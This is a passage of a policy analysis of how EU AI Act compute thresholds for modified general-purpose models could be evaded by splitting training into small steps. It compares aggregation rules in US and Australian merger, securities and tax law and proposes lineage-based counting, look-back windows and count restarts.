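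The provider doesn't need to split its changes to get this benefit, though it might have needed to under the AI Office's April 2025 draft. A single update of 5 × 10^24 FLOP would have exceeded the draft's threshold of about 3 × 10^24 FLOP for a distinct model, while two updates of 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP each would have stayed below it. The final text treats both cases the same.

*Is the AI Act any clearer with respect to GPAI models?* (2025), by the law firm Clifford Chance, reads the guidelines in the same way. It says there is an argument that the original provider keeps the later deadline unless it carries out another large pre-training run, which would create a new model. The Commission defines this "foundational training run" as one conducted on a large amount of data to build general capabilities, but sets no minimum compute for it. A provider that trained old weights on trillions of new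 tokens could therefore call this further development of the same model, though the Commission could reply that at some point the new training becomes the foundational training run.

Other companies that modify an old model normally have no provider duties, either before or after 2027, if they stay within the one-third criterion. If they exceed it, Clifford Chance thinks the rules apply to the modified model straight away, even though the original is still exempt.

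Shortly before the guidelines came out, *Modified GPAI Models, EU AI Act* (2025), by another law firm, Simmons & Simmons, argued for giving everyone the later deadline. It called regulating a minor change to an exempt model "farcical" and pointed out that a modifier can't easily document changes to a model whose documentation doesn't exist yet. These are good arguments about small modifications, but the one-third criterion now excludes most of those. For large modifications, the proposal would have created a much bigger loophole than splitting does, since anyone could have postponed their duties until 2027 by starting from an old open model.

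The benefit lasts only another eight months and shrinks as old models fall behind. OpenAI, at least, makes no such claim for two of its recent models. Its *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.2* (2026) and *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.5* (2026) both state that the model "is not a modification or a fine-tune of a prior model". Outsiders can't easily check such statements by providers. Even as versions of GPT-5, the two models wouldn't have qualified for the later deadline, because OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, five days too late, as Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* (2025) notes.

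### When splitting pays

Splitting a modification saves no compute and probably costs a little more, since the company has to prepare and perhaps release several versions. It helps only a company that wants to make a change large enough to trigger duties, and only if those duties depend on the size of each step. Most companies that fine-tune models use a small fraction of the compute that would trigger duties, so they have nothing to gain.

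A company modifying an ordinary model avoids only a modest amount of paperwork by staying under the threshold, because a new provider has to document only its own changes and should already have most of the information. A company that doesn't want to reveal where its data came from might still want to avoid publishing the training summary.

The motive to split changes is stronger when systemic-risk duties would otherwise apply. At Heim and Koessler's prices, one-third of 10^25 FLOP costs only about $2.3 million. A company that can spend that much on a training run might still find it expensive to meet the duties for as long as the model stays on the market. This applies to companies that modify a systemic-risk model and to companies that take a smaller model past the threshold.

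Such a company would have to weigh the savings against the risk of a fine, because the Commission could still find the change significant. It may also have easier ways to stay below the one-third threshold, such as shifting compute into data generation if the original is an ordinary model, or choosing a defensible estimation method that gives a favourable result. If a regulator closed off these options, splitting would become more attractive by comparison.

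In *Training Compute Thresholds - Key Considerations for the EU AI Act*, a study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) argue that any definition of cumulative compute gives developers an incentive to find designs that technically comply but defeat the definition's purpose. They also observe that frequent updates make it hard to tell a new model from a modified one, so a modification split into small steps might look much like an ordinary release schedule.

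The study uses DeepSeek's R1 model to show how large such updates can be. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, spent about 20% of the model's training compute after the pre-training stage, which is about a quarter of the compute used for pre-training. DeepSeek was working on its own model, but a downstream modifier that did the same to someone else's would have stayed within the one-third criterion. If the modifier then did it again, its two updates together would have used about half as much compute as the base model.

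### Large modifications so far

The Commission wrote in July 2025 that few modifications might currently meet the criterion. Less than a year later, Cursor, which makes an AI coding tool, had released two models that appear to exceed it many times over.

Cursor released Composer 2 in March 2026 without announcing that it was built on Kimi K2.5, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Cursor confirmed this after users noticed references to Kimi. According to eWEEK's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* (2026), Cursor's Lee Robinson said that Kimi accounted for roughly a quarter of the total training compute and Cursor's own training for the rest. The modification therefore used about three times as much compute as the original model, or about nine times the one-third criterion.

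Its successor, Composer 2.5, followed in May. The Decoder's *Cursor's Composer 2.5 matches Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 benchmarks* reports that, according to Cursor, 85% of the compute went into Cursor's own additional training and reinforcement learning. If the remaining 15% was Kimi's original training, the modification used about 5.7 times the base model's compute, or seventeen times the criterion.

These are the company's own rounded figures, and they may include work that the Commission wouldn't count for an ordinary model, such as generating attempts in reinforcement learning. But bringing the ratio below a third would require excluding more than eight-ninths of Cursor's compute for Composer 2, and about 94% for Composer 2.5.

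By this criterion, Cursor is the provider of both models if it supplies them in the EU, and it would have to count Kimi's training compute as well as its own. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) lists the base model at 1.04 trillion parameters, with 32 billion active for each token. By the standard estimate, training such a model takes about 1.9 × 10^11 FLOP per token. If Kimi accounts for a quarter of the total, Composer 2 is above 10^25 FLOP as long as Kimi's training took more than 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP, or about 13 trillion tokens, which is plausible for a large model.

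Cursor could argue that Composer, as a model specialised in coding, isn't a general-purpose model. The AI Office's draft guidelines listed a model trained only on code as an example that might fall outside the rules for this reason. The Commission left this example out of the final guidelines, and Composer began as a general model, so the argument looks weaker now.

Neither Composer 2 nor Composer 2.5 is evidence of evasion. In a statement reproduced by Willison (2026), a software developer, Moonshot said that Cursor was using Kimi under an authorised commercial partnership. Cursor also did not build one Composer model on the other. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* says that both started from the same Kimi checkpoint (saved set of weights). They are separate branches, each with one very large modification, so adding their compute together would count work that went into only one of them.

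If a regulator compared each step with the version before it, a company could have divided a modification the size of Composer 2's into five steps, none above the one-third threshold. A modification the size of Composer 2.5's would have needed seven. Cursor already trains in stages. For Composer 2, it continued pre-training on data consisting mostly of code, trained the model to handle longer inputs, fine-tuned it on selected coding tasks, and then applied reinforcement learning. These stages differ greatly in size and belong to a single release, so they wouldn't qualify as separate small modifications, but a company that wanted to split its work could use the breaks between stages like these.

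Cursor's experiments also suggest that a regulator could underestimate such steps by testing each one separately, because part of the benefit of an early step may appear only after a later one. Cursor gave three versions of a smaller model, Qwen3-Coder-30B-A3B, different amounts of continued pre-training. It then fine-tuned each version on the same small dataset and put it through an identical reinforcement-learning run. The versions with lower loss after fine-tuning earned higher rewards by the end of that run.

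Companies that can afford modifications this large may stop making them. Cursor says it is now training a much larger model from scratch with SpaceXAI, using ten times as much total compute. Because this is a new model, Cursor would be its provider however it divided up the training.

There is no publicly documented case of a developer splitting a modification to stay below a compute threshold. This is only weak evidence that nobody has done it, because the Commission has had enforcement powers for just four months, and a modifier that uses no more than a third of the original model's training compute normally has nothing to report. Even Cursor's modifications, which were far too large to stay under the threshold, became public because users found the name of the base model.

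## Whose changes are added together

A rule that adds up every step would stop a chain of one-third steps at the second one. Lawmakers writing such a rule have to decide which steps to add together. If they counted only the steps of a single developer, developers could take turns, so the rule also has to cover connected developers. American laws on cash, mergers and share purchases have dealt with this problem for decades, and they differ on whose actions are added together.

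### How other laws decide who counts as one person

American banks must report any cash transaction above $10,000, according to *§ 1010.311 Filing obligations for reports of transactions in currency* in the eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations. *Treasury Rethinks AML Rules for Banks That Know Their Customers* (PYMNTS, 2026) reported that the Treasury was considering a higher figure in September 2026. A customer could try to avoid a report by splitting $15,000 into two deposits of $7,500, so the eCFR's *§ 1010.313 Aggregation* sets out when banks must combine transactions. A bank must treat several transactions as one if it knows that they are "by or on behalf of any person" and that they add up to more than $10,000 paid in, or more than $10,000 taken out, in one business day. All of the bank's domestic branches count as the same bank.

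"By" and "on behalf of" are separate tests, so a bank must add together deposits made by one person even if the money belongs to different owners. In *Currency Transaction Report Aggregation for Businesses with Common Ownership* (2012), FinCEN, the Treasury's financial-crime bureau, gives the example of someone who deposits $5,000 in a personal account and later that day $6,000 in an employer's account. The bank must report $11,000 if it knows about both deposits, but the rule doesn't require it to ask other banks. Splitting deposits to prevent a report is a separate crime, called structuring.

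American merger law treats a corporate group as one buyer, which must notify the competition authorities before a large acquisition. The FTC (Federal Trade Commission) defines the "person" making the acquisition as an ultimate parent plus everything it controls, directly or indirectly. A parent controls a corporation if it holds at least 50% of the voting shares or has a contractual right to appoint at least half of the directors. The parent can be an individual, and a joint venture with two equal owners counts as part of both owners' groups. The Code of Federal Regulations (2010) also includes whatever the buyer will hold through agents or "other entities acting on behalf of such person".

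Banks follow a more lenient rule for groups. FinCEN tells them to presume that separately incorporated businesses are independent, even if they have the same owner. A bank can drop that presumption if, for example, the businesses share staff and an address, or repeatedly pay each other's bills. This difference makes sense because a bank sees only part of its customers' affairs, whereas a company planning an acquisition knows who owns it.

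Securities law can also combine the holdings of investors with no common owner. An investor who acquires more than 5% of a class of a public company's voting shares must disclose it, and three investors could otherwise avoid this by agreeing to buy 4% each. Since 1968, section 13(d)(3) of the Securities Exchange Act has treated people who act as a group to acquire, hold or sell shares as one person. According to Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) guidance in the Federal Register (2023), the investors don't need a written agreement, but there must be evidence of at least an informal arrangement or coordination towards a common purpose. Buying the same shares isn't conclusive, and a chance contact or a discussion at a conference isn't enough.

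Two court cases described by the law firm Cleary Gottlieb (2026) show what such evidence looks like. In *Augenbaum v. Anson*, a shareholder claimed that several funds had together held more than 10% of a company, the threshold for a rule on insiders' trading profits that uses the same group test. The court found that a jury could infer an agreement because the funds had commented on a shared draft of the terms and knew each other's plans, partly through messages from the agent arranging the deal. In *Litzler v. CC Investments*, the only evidence was that the investors had signed a common agreement negotiated by a common lawyer, and the court ruled for the investors.

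### What these rules depend on

To apply any of these laws, the authorities must be able to attribute each act to a person and measure the acts in a unit that can be added. Two deposits of $6,000 make $12,000, and a shareholder can work out a percentage because the company publishes how many shares exist. Someone other than the person under scrutiny also usually has a record, such as the bank that took the deposit, a broker holding the shares for a customer, or the seller in an acquisition.

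Training a model meets these conditions less well. The developer may be an anonymous account on a model-hosting site. FLOP can be added up, but the original developer often keeps its total secret, and the European Commission accepts estimates that are off by 30%. A developer that trains on its own chips has no counterparty, so there may be no outside record.

FLOP also differ from dollars because one training run can contribute to thousands of later models, while a dollar can be in only one account at a time. A regulator therefore has to decide both whose work to count and which of that person's work went into a given model.

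### Four kinds of chain

The cash rule works well for a developer that makes every change itself, because one person has taken all the steps and a regulator could add them together. The European Commission already does this for an original provider's later work on its own model and could do the same for downstream modifiers.

The rule should count only the steps that lead to a particular model towards that model's total, not everything the developer does. A company might make ten specialised versions of the same base model, each with compute equal to 5% of the base's. It would have used 50% in total, but no version would have received more than 5%. Under this rule, Cursor's two Composer models would have separate totals.

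For a corporate group, the merger definition works better than the banks' presumption of independence. Sister companies that took turns modifying a model would count as one person because they have the same ultimate parent, and nobody would have to prove that they had a plan. AI law already has a precedent for grouping affiliates, since California's SB 53 combines their revenue to determine which developers are large.

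A fixed 50% threshold is easy to apply, but companies can avoid it by staying just below it. A parent with 49% of a laboratory's shares and no right to appoint directors would fall outside the FTC's merger definition, however much influence it had. A regulator could also consider the kind of evidence FinCEN lists, such as shared staff or one company regularly paying for another's chips. The FTC's definition also treats two corporations controlled by the same foreign state as separate persons, because a state is not an "entity" under the rules. Two state-owned laboratories could take turns changing a model without having their changes added together.

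A developer might instead hire a different contractor for each step. Merger law would attribute the contractors' work to the client, because they act on its behalf. European rules already do this for work done on an original provider's behalf, according to Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025). Attributing the work to the client is also fairer than applying the cash rule's "by" test. A contractor might modify a base model for one client and then modify the result for another, and it would be odd to hold the contractor responsible for the combined changes if it released neither model.

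These methods fail when strangers build on each other's work. Suppose four unconnected developers on a model hub each add 10% of the base model's compute, one after another. The last version has received an extra 40% of the base model's compute, but no developer controls or works for any other, so they would count as four separate persons under the cash and merger rules. They probably would under the securities test too, because each developer has downloaded a public file and trained it further, which is less contact than the investors had in *Litzler*. Accepting the same open-source licence doesn't amount to a common plan either.

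The group test would still be useful against unrelated companies that collude. If several companies agreed in advance who would train which stage, their messages and shared training plans could show coordination, as the funds' messages did in *Augenbaum*. A volunteer collective that assigned stages to its members might also count as a group. The law firm Freshfields notes that under the European Commission's approach to consortia, the provider is typically the coordinator, which suggests that the coordinator would carry the duties in these cases too.

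Loosening the test until it covered strangers would be a mistake. When the SEC proposed new wording for its group rule, many commenters objected that it would remove the need for an agreement, and some warned that shareholders would be afraid to talk to each other. The SEC replied that it had never intended this and dropped the wording. Under such a test, open-model developers would have more reason to worry than shareholders did, because publishing a model could make them responsible for whatever strangers did with it.

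Securities law can treat unconnected investors separately because three investors with 4% each have little joint influence over a company unless they coordinate. But the effects of training accumulate in a model's weights even if the people who did the training have never heard of each other. To catch a series of small changes by unconnected developers, a regulator has to add up the work done on the model, whoever did it.

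### Counting along a branching history

Adding up the changes to a model requires a record of its lineage, meaning which models it was made from. A lineage is usually a graph rather than a simple list, because many developers can start from the same base (a fork) and a developer can combine two models (a merge), for example by averaging their weights.

Suppose base model B took 6 × 10^24 FLOP to train. One developer trains it on mathematics with another 1.5 × 10^24, producing model M. A second developer trains B on code with 1.2 × 10^24, producing model C. The first developer also trains M on legal texts with 9 × 10^23 but abandons the result. A third developer averages the weights of M and C, trains the merged model with 8 × 10^23 and releases it as model F.

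| Method | Calculation, in units of 10^24 FLOP | Total for F |
|---|---|---|
| Follow only one parent, M | 6 + 1.5 + 0.8 | 8.3 |
| Add the totals of both parents | (6 + 1.5) + (6 + 1.2) + 0.8 | 15.5 |
| Count every run since the base, including the abandoned one | 6 + 1.5 + 1.2 + 0.9 + 0.8 | 10.4 |
| Count each run that led to F once | 6 + 1.5 + 1.2 + 0.8 | 9.5 |

The last method is right. Following one parent leaves out the work on code, and adding both parents' totals counts the base's training twice. The abandoned legal version contributed nothing to F. F is below the systemic-risk threshold of 10^25 FLOP by the correct count but above it by two of the others.

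For any merge, the regulator can add the parents' totals and subtract whatever they share:

T(merged) = T(M) + T(C) − T(shared)

Here the total is 7.5 + 7.2 − 6 = 8.7, and the final training brings it to 9.5. With a longer history, it is safer to list every training run that led to either parent and add them up, counting each run once.

This fits the European Commission's definition of cumulative compute, which includes compute used to produce merged weights but not compute spent on failed experiments. If someone used the abandoned version to generate training data for F, the compute spent generating that data would count, unless the data were publicly accessible.

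The example also shows how the one-third criterion can fail when a model has a branching history. A third of the base model's compute is 2 × 10^24 FLOP, and no single run after the base used that much. But the later work in F used 3.5 × 10^24 FLOP in total, or 58% of the base model's compute.

Merging makes compute a less reliable guide to how much a model has changed. Averaging two models with 70 billion parameters takes about two operations per parameter, or 1.4 × 10^11 FLOP in total, a negligible amount. Yet it can add all the compute behind one model to the total of another. Someone who mixed just 1% of C into M would add 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP to the count but might barely alter the model. Counting each parent's later training in proportion to its share of the mix would avoid this, but an even mix of M and C would then count as 1.35 × 10^24 FLOP since the base, less than M alone, even if it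 kept most of both models' skills. Counting each run in full is more cautious, and its errors are easier to correct because a developer can show that a merged model has hardly changed.

### Distillation and adapters

Distillation transfers capability from one model to another without copying any weights, so a record that covers only weights shows no connection between the two.

Training a new model on an existing model's output can take little compute. Suppose the existing model has 200 billion parameters and took 2 × 10^25 FLOP to train. Generating a trillion tokens with it takes 4 × 10^23 FLOP, at roughly two operations per parameter for each token. Training a new model with 30 billion parameters on those tokens takes another 1.8 × 10^23 FLOP. The new model's total under the EU rules is 5.8 × 10^23 FLOP, about 3% of the existing model's training compute. If the developer makes the generated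 data public, only the 1.8 × 10^23 FLOP counts.

A developer could therefore use distillation to keep a model's earlier changes from being counted. It would generate examples with the last model in a chain and train new weights on them. The new model would probably be weaker than the old one at tasks the examples didn't cover, but it may still be good enough if the developer cares mainly about one ability.

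Adding the existing model's full training compute to the new model's total would stop this but would be hard to apply. The internet contains a lot of text written by AI models, so almost any new language model has learned something from several older ones. A lineage record could instead list deliberate distillation as a separate kind of link. This would add nothing to the total, but the regulator would know that the new model may be more capable than its compute suggests. New York's original RAISE Act also treated distilled models separately. It covered a model distilled from a frontier model if the new model's own compute cost more than $5 million, compared with $100 million for other models.

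Adapters cause the opposite problem, because the base model's weights stay the same. An adapter is a small set of extra weights that a developer trains to work with a particular base. Users load it alongside the base and can usually remove it. The file may be tiny, but its size is a poor guide to the compute used in training, which runs every token through the whole base model. By the standard estimate, this takes about four operations per parameter per token instead of six, because the program doesn't have to calculate changes to the base's own weights.

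Users can also combine adapters in ways no developer planned. A user who loads nine adapters from different developers, each trained with 4% of the base model's compute, has added 36%, more than a third. But nobody has released that combination, and it may work badly because the adapters weren't trained together. If the user removes one, the total falls to 32%, below a third.

A workable rule would add up the adapters that one supplier distributes together or tells customers to load together, so that a company couldn't avoid the rule by selling a large modification as separate files. Treating every possible combination of adapters as a model would make little sense. An adapter that someone permanently merges into the base weights should count like any other training step.

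### Making the last modifier responsible

After totaling the changes to a model, a regulator still has to decide who must carry out the duties. The simplest rule would attribute all the work since the base to whoever made the latest change. Developers could then not keep a chain of changes under the threshold just by passing the model from one to another. In the example above, the developer of F would become a provider, because F contains later work equal to 58% of the base.

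But that developer contributed only 13%, and other cases would be much harsher. Suppose unconnected developers modify a model trained with 10^24 FLOP one after another, each adding 1% to the total compute so far. The 29th would push the added compute past a third of the original and become a provider. That developer would have used about 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, which costs roughly $9,000 at Heim and Koessler's prices and is 4% of the added compute. Everyone who modified the model afterwards would also become a provider, even for a trivial change, unless something restarted the count.

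It is also unclear what the 29th modifier should have to document. Under the current guidelines, a modifier's documentation and training summary need only cover its own changes. If that limit stayed, 96% of the work since the base model would remain undocumented, and the rule would achieve very little. If the modifier had to document all the changes since the base model, it would need to describe data that 28 unrelated developers had collected and may never have disclosed.

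This objection is weaker for the systemic-risk duties. A company can test a finished model for dangerous abilities without knowing who trained it or what data they used, although a small developer may not be able to afford the tests. Lawmakers have a better case for making the last modifier responsible when the total passes 10^25 FLOP than when it passes a third of the base model's compute.

A knowledge condition like the banks' would protect modifiers who couldn't have discovered the model's history. The European Commission's April 2025 draft had one in its combined test. But a developer might choose a base model with no published history, or avoid asking about it, to benefit from the condition. The Commission's low fallback values discourage this where the original compute is unknown, and a similar presumption could apply to missing steps in a model's lineage.

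The developer that did most of the work might also stop just below the threshold and let a small company with few assets take the final step. If the developer controlled or hired that company, the merger and agency rules would attribute the step to the developer. If it only published the model and waited, all the duties would fall on whoever modified it next. Cautious developers would then avoid any open model close to the threshold, even if they only wanted to fix a fault in it.

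Lawmakers could soften the rule by exempting anyone whose own changes to the model add up to less than, say, 5% of the base model's compute. This would exempt the 29th modifier above but not the developer of F. Small steps could again accumulate without making anyone a provider, but only slowly. From a base of 10^24 FLOP, it would take 184 separate developers, each adding 4.9% of the base, to pass 10^25, compared with 28 if each added one-third of the base. A company that recruited 184 helpers would also leave plenty of evidence of coordination, and a regulator could then add their work together under the group test.

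## How far back the count should reach

A rule that adds up modifications needs a starting point. Lawmakers could count every change since the base model, or only those within a look-back window, a fixed period before the latest change. Under a window, a developer can wait for an old change to drop out of the count and then make another. Merger and tax rules use windows of between 180 days and three years, and they differ in what they add up.

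### Four windows

The shortest of the four, 180 days, applies to American companies that buy assets, such as factories or patents, rather than shares. To work out whether it must notify the authorities of a purchase, a buyer adds any assets it acquired from the same seller in the previous 180 days. LegalFix's *Aggregation of voting securities, assets and non-corporate interests* reproduces the rule, 16 CFR 801.13, with an example. A buyer acquires assets worth $45 million on 31 January and signs a letter of intent on 30 March for another $45 million. Neither purchase exceeds the threshold of $50 million (before adjustment), but the total does. If the buyer had waited until August to sign, it could have ignored the January purchase. Buyers can also ignore assets they have since sold and purchases they already had to report.

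Under Article 5(2) of EU Regulation 139/2004, the European Commission treats deals between the same parties within two years as one when it decides whether the companies' turnover is large enough for it to review the merger (European Commission, 2008). Each deal must give the buyer control of a business, but the businesses can be in different sectors. Deals between other companies in the same two groups also count. The rule doesn't combine purchases from unrelated sellers.

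Australia made merger notification mandatory on 1 January 2026 and counts acquisitions over three years. Under the Australian Treasury's *Competition and Consumer (Notification of Acquisitions) Determination 2025* (2026), a company adds up its acquisitions of businesses that mainly deal in the same or substitutable goods or services, whoever sold them and wherever in Australia they operate. Humphries and Ng, in *Serial killers?*, relate this rule to "roll-ups", the strategy of buying many small firms in one industry.

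According to *About thresholds and exemptions*, by Australia's competition regulator (the ACCC), a group with Australian revenue of at least A$500 million must notify an acquisition once the businesses it has bought in three years have combined revenue of at least A$10 million. For smaller groups the figure is A$50 million, provided that buyer and target together have revenue of at least A$200 million. If one of the larger groups buys four clinics with revenue of A$3 million each, from four different owners, it must notify the fourth purchase. But businesses with revenue below A$2 million don't count, so the same group could buy any number of clinics with revenue of A$1.9 million each without notifying.

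That exemption would be risky in a rule about models. If regulators ignored every training run below 1% of the base model's compute, a developer could split a large modification into runs of 0.9% each. Basing the exemption on the developer's combined changes would prevent this.

The fourth window comes from tax law. A company can set past losses against later profits to pay less tax. Section 382 of the U.S. *Internal Revenue Code* limits this after an "ownership change", which happens when shareholders with at least 5% of the company have together gained more than 50 percentage points within three years. According to Tax Notes, the calculation takes each large shareholder whose stake has risen, measures the rise from that shareholder's lowest point in the period, and adds the results. The shareholders needn't know each other. The law also treats everyone with less than 5% as a single shareholder,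 because the test measures how much of the company has changed hands.

### Why lawmakers limit the count

The Federal Trade Commission's *Premerger Notification; Reporting and Waiting Period Requirements* (1978) explains why American officials chose 180 days. They wanted to stop buyers from splitting a purchase into pieces below the threshold, then $15 million, and thought 180 days was long enough to discourage this. They admitted that buyers could still do it by waiting at least 180 days between completing one purchase and agreeing to the next, though officials might treat a series agreed in advance as one deal. Nobody who commented on the draft rules objected to the length of the period.

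The officials could tolerate this gap partly because a buyer who purchases half of a factory's equipment and waits six months to buy the rest risks losing it to a competitor or having to pay more.

Old asset purchases also become less relevant. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) reasoned that after a while, purchased assets belong to the buyer's business and have little to do with the seller's. It treated shares differently because a shareholder keeps its influence over the company for as long as it holds them. American merger law therefore has no time window for share purchases, and a buyer acquiring more shares in a company normally adds those it already holds, according to the FTC.

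Windows also limit the records companies must keep and let them treat old deals as closed. The Association of Corporate Counsel's *Australia's new mandatory merger control regime* advises companies to keep a rolling three-year log of relevant acquisitions, including those of connected companies. Australia reduces the work further by using each target's revenue at the date of the original contract, so nobody has to value old deals again.

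It isn't clear yet how much work the Australian count causes. Gilbert + Tobin's *New merger regime first quarter insights* reports 158 notifications and waiver applications in the first three months of 2026, but that figure covers the whole regime, including single large deals.

### A window turns a limit on size into a limit on speed

Suppose a rule lets a downstream modifier add up to one-third of the base model's compute within a window of length W. A patient developer adds a third on the first day, waits until that step leaves the window, and adds another third. Over a period H, the number of steps it can take is:

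n = floor(H / W) + 1

Three years is 1,095 days, so with a 180-day window the developer can take floor(1,095/180) + 1 = 7 steps. "Floor" means rounding down to a whole number, and the extra one is the step on the first day. Together, the seven steps add 7/3, or about 2.33, times the base model's compute.

| Window | Steps in three years | Compute added, as a multiple of the base | A chain can pass 10^25 FLOP within three years if the base is above |
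|---|---|---|---|
| 180 days | 7 | 2.33 | 3 × 10^24 FLOP |
| Two years | 2 | 0.67 | 6 × 10^24 FLOP |
| Three years | 2 | 0.67 | 6 × 10^24 FLOP |
| No time limit | 1 | 0.33 | 7.5 × 10^24 FLOP |

The two-year and three-year windows give the same result here only because the formula allows a step on the last day of the third year. Over six years, the developer could add 4.33 times the base model's compute with a 180-day window, 1.33 times with a two-year window, and 1.0 times with a three-year window.

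Even a short window slows a long chain considerably. A developer would need 28 steps, each adding a third of the base model's compute, to take a model from 10^24 FLOP past 10^25. With 180 days between steps, that would take more than 13 years. A window is least effective when the base model is close to 10^25, since one or two steps are enough to pass it.

These figures assume that the regulator always compares the total with the original base model. If the permitted amount instead grew with the model, a developer starting from the same point could pass 10^25 FLOP in nine steps, taking just under four years. The Federal Trade Commission had a similar problem with percentages. In 1978, American law had a threshold of 15% of the seller's assets as well as a dollar threshold, but each sale changes the seller's remaining assets, so percentages from two sales can't simply be added. The agency applied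 its 180-day rule only to the dollar threshold. A regulator can do much the same for models by adding up the FLOP first and dividing the total once by the compute of the original base.

The three-year window in tax law has the same weakness as any other window. An investor could buy 25% of a company's shares, another 25% eighteen months later, another 25% just over three years after the first purchase, and the last 25% just over three years after the second. After each purchase, the investor's stake would be at most 50 percentage points above its lowest level in the previous three years. If no other rule applied, the investor would go from owning nothing to owning the whole company in about four and a half years without triggering an ownership change.

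Regulators would also have to decide when a step counts. If it counted on the day of release, a developer could train the next version while waiting for the window to allow its release, losing some sales but no training time. Counting compute on the day it is used would prevent this, and would also work for a developer that trains continuously. With a 180-day window, that developer could still use 0.18% of the base model's compute every day without exceeding a third of it in any window. Over three years, this would add up to about twice the base model's compute.

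### Do the reasons for windows apply to models?

The argument that earlier changes lose relevance over time is weak for models, because the effects of training stay in the weights. Later training may weaken a skill that earlier training added, but how much depends on the data and the method. If nobody trains the model further, it can do the same things in three years as it can today. So earlier training is more like shares a buyer still holds than assets a seller has sold, and American merger law counts shares still held without a time limit.

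The rules on assets that a company has since sold have a counterpart for models, because a count that follows a model's lineage leaves out abandoned training, no matter how recent.

A better argument for a window is that developers replace models quickly. Cursor's two Composer models came out two months apart. A company in that market that paused for 180 days after every step would fall several releases behind its competitors, so even a short window might deter it from waiting for earlier steps to drop out of the count. With a two-year window, most commercial products would disappear before any of their training dropped out. That window would give nearly the same result as an unlimited count, and companies would know when an old change would stop counting.

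A lineage can last much longer than any version in it. A company may replace its product every few months and build each new version on the weights of the last. Anyone can also resume work on an open model years after its developers have moved on. Someone with no competitors to keep up with, such as a group that wants a model for one harmful purpose, loses little by waiting.

The release of better models doesn't justify leaving older training out of a model's compute count, because a developer can bring an old model close to the frontier through many separate steps. As long as the EU presumes systemic risk above a fixed 10^25 FLOP, compute from 2024 counts as much toward that figure as compute from 2026. Relaxing the duties for models well behind the leaders could be justified, since those models matter less commercially and are perhaps less worrying relative to what else is available. If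 better models are already public, an old one that slowly reaches the same level adds little risk.

Record-keeping should usually be easier for training than for acquisitions. A developer needs to note the starting version, date and compute of each run, and the compute figure never changes afterwards, whereas an American buyer adding to a shareholding has to value its old shares at current prices. A window would excuse later developers from looking for records that earlier ones had lost or kept secret, but it would also excuse developers who had the records.

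### Restarting the count after an assessment

A regulator could count every change since the last fully assessed version, so that a developer would gain nothing by waiting for old changes to expire. When their total compute exceeded a third of the base model's compute, the modifier would have to carry out the duties for the whole model, and the count would return to zero.

Some existing laws restart the count in this way. Under US merger rules, a buyer adding up its asset purchases leaves out earlier ones that it had to report. After reporting a share purchase, it can normally buy more shares in the same company for five years without reporting again, until it reaches a higher threshold. Section 382 of the US tax code starts a new testing period on the day after an ownership change.

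Australia restarts the count only in part. Acquisitions that a company notified because they were large enough by themselves no longer count toward the three-year total, but those it notified only because of the total still do. So once a serial buyer exceeds the threshold for the total, it must notify each further acquisition in the same market, apart from very small or otherwise exempt ones, until enough old deals fall outside the three-year period. Each notification costs A$56,800, according to the Association of Corporate Counsel, unless the company obtains a waiver, which costs A$8,300 to apply for.

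The difference would be large for a company that updates a model regularly. Suppose it adds 10% of the base model's compute on the first day and every four months after that, for three years. The ten updates together use as much compute as the base model.

| Rule | Updates that trigger an assessment | Most compute added without an assessment |
|---|---|---|
| 180-day window | None | 100% of the base |
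| Two-year window, no restart | Seven | 30% of the base |
| No window, restart after each assessment | Two | 30% of the base |

The 180-day window never contains more than two updates, which total 20%. With the two-year window, the total passes a third at the fourth update, when it reaches 40%, but it is also above a third at every later update. If the count restarts after each assessment, only the fourth and eighth updates trigger one.

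If the company instead made an update every eight months, even the two-year window would never contain more than three updates, so the company could continue indefinitely without an assessment. The count with a restart would still catch every fourth update. In this example, this count catches slow chains that the windows miss and requires far fewer assessments of a company that updates often.

A restart of the count should apply to the model, so that anyone who builds on an assessed version begins at zero. This would spare small developers from having to investigate earlier changes and give them a reason to choose recently assessed models. They would need a reliable way to find out which versions those are.

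The restart should affect only the one-third comparison. The running total for the 10^25 threshold has to include all the compute behind the weights, or a developer could keep a model below the threshold by having it assessed often enough.

A developer might also arrange a superficial assessment shortly before adding the most dangerous training, so that it could use another third of the base model's compute without triggering duties. The regulator would need the power to reject an inadequate assessment and leave the count where it was. EU law doesn't require providers of ordinary general-purpose models to assess risks, so for them the count could restart when a provider had documented all the changes since the last documented version.

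### Objections to an unlimited count

Without a time limit, ordinary maintenance would eventually make a company a provider. A company that uses 1% of the base model's compute each month to correct errors would pass a third of that compute in the 34th month, even if no single update was significant. It might delay a useful repair to stay below that level. Restarting the count would reduce the problem, because the company would face the duties only about once every 34 months. By then, it would also have used about as much compute to change the model as someone who made one large modification.

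Missing records are a harder problem, because a count with no time limit may rely on guesses about how a five-year-old model was changed. If the regulator assumed a low limit wherever earlier changes were unknown, an honest small developer might exceed it with a modest change.

Companies would also complain that the rule applied to work they did before it existed. The Federal Trade Commission faced this objection in 1978, when commenters accused it of retroactively regulating old shareholdings. It replied that if old holdings didn't count, investors who already had large ones could increase them without the authorities knowing. Its rule required nothing of investors until they bought more shares. A rule for models could likewise count old training but impose duties only when someone modified the model again.

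The strength of these objections depends on which duties apply. For an ordinary model, leaving out old steps mostly means that some documentation is incomplete, and the oldest documentation is the hardest to reconstruct. A window of two or three years would be a reasonable compromise for these models. For a model that may pose systemic risk, letting a step expire could mean that nobody tests a dangerous ability the training produced. The developer can test the finished model even if the early records are gone, so there is much less reason to let old steps expire.

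## Treating planned steps as a single transaction

Counting past changes, with or without a time window, requires a written rule, and the EU guidelines have none for downstream modifiers. Tax courts have often dealt with split transactions without such a rule. When a taxpayer reaches a result in several steps, American and British judges can treat the steps as one transaction if they belong together. A regulator could try something similar by reading "the modification" in the EU guidelines to mean a whole planned series of changes, but deciding which steps belong together would be hard.

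### Three American tests

American judges call their rule the step transaction doctrine. The Tax Adviser quotes the US Tax Court's description of a taxpayer who wants to get from point A to point D and stops at B and C only to change the tax consequences. Courts can ignore those stops, and they have used three tests to decide when to.

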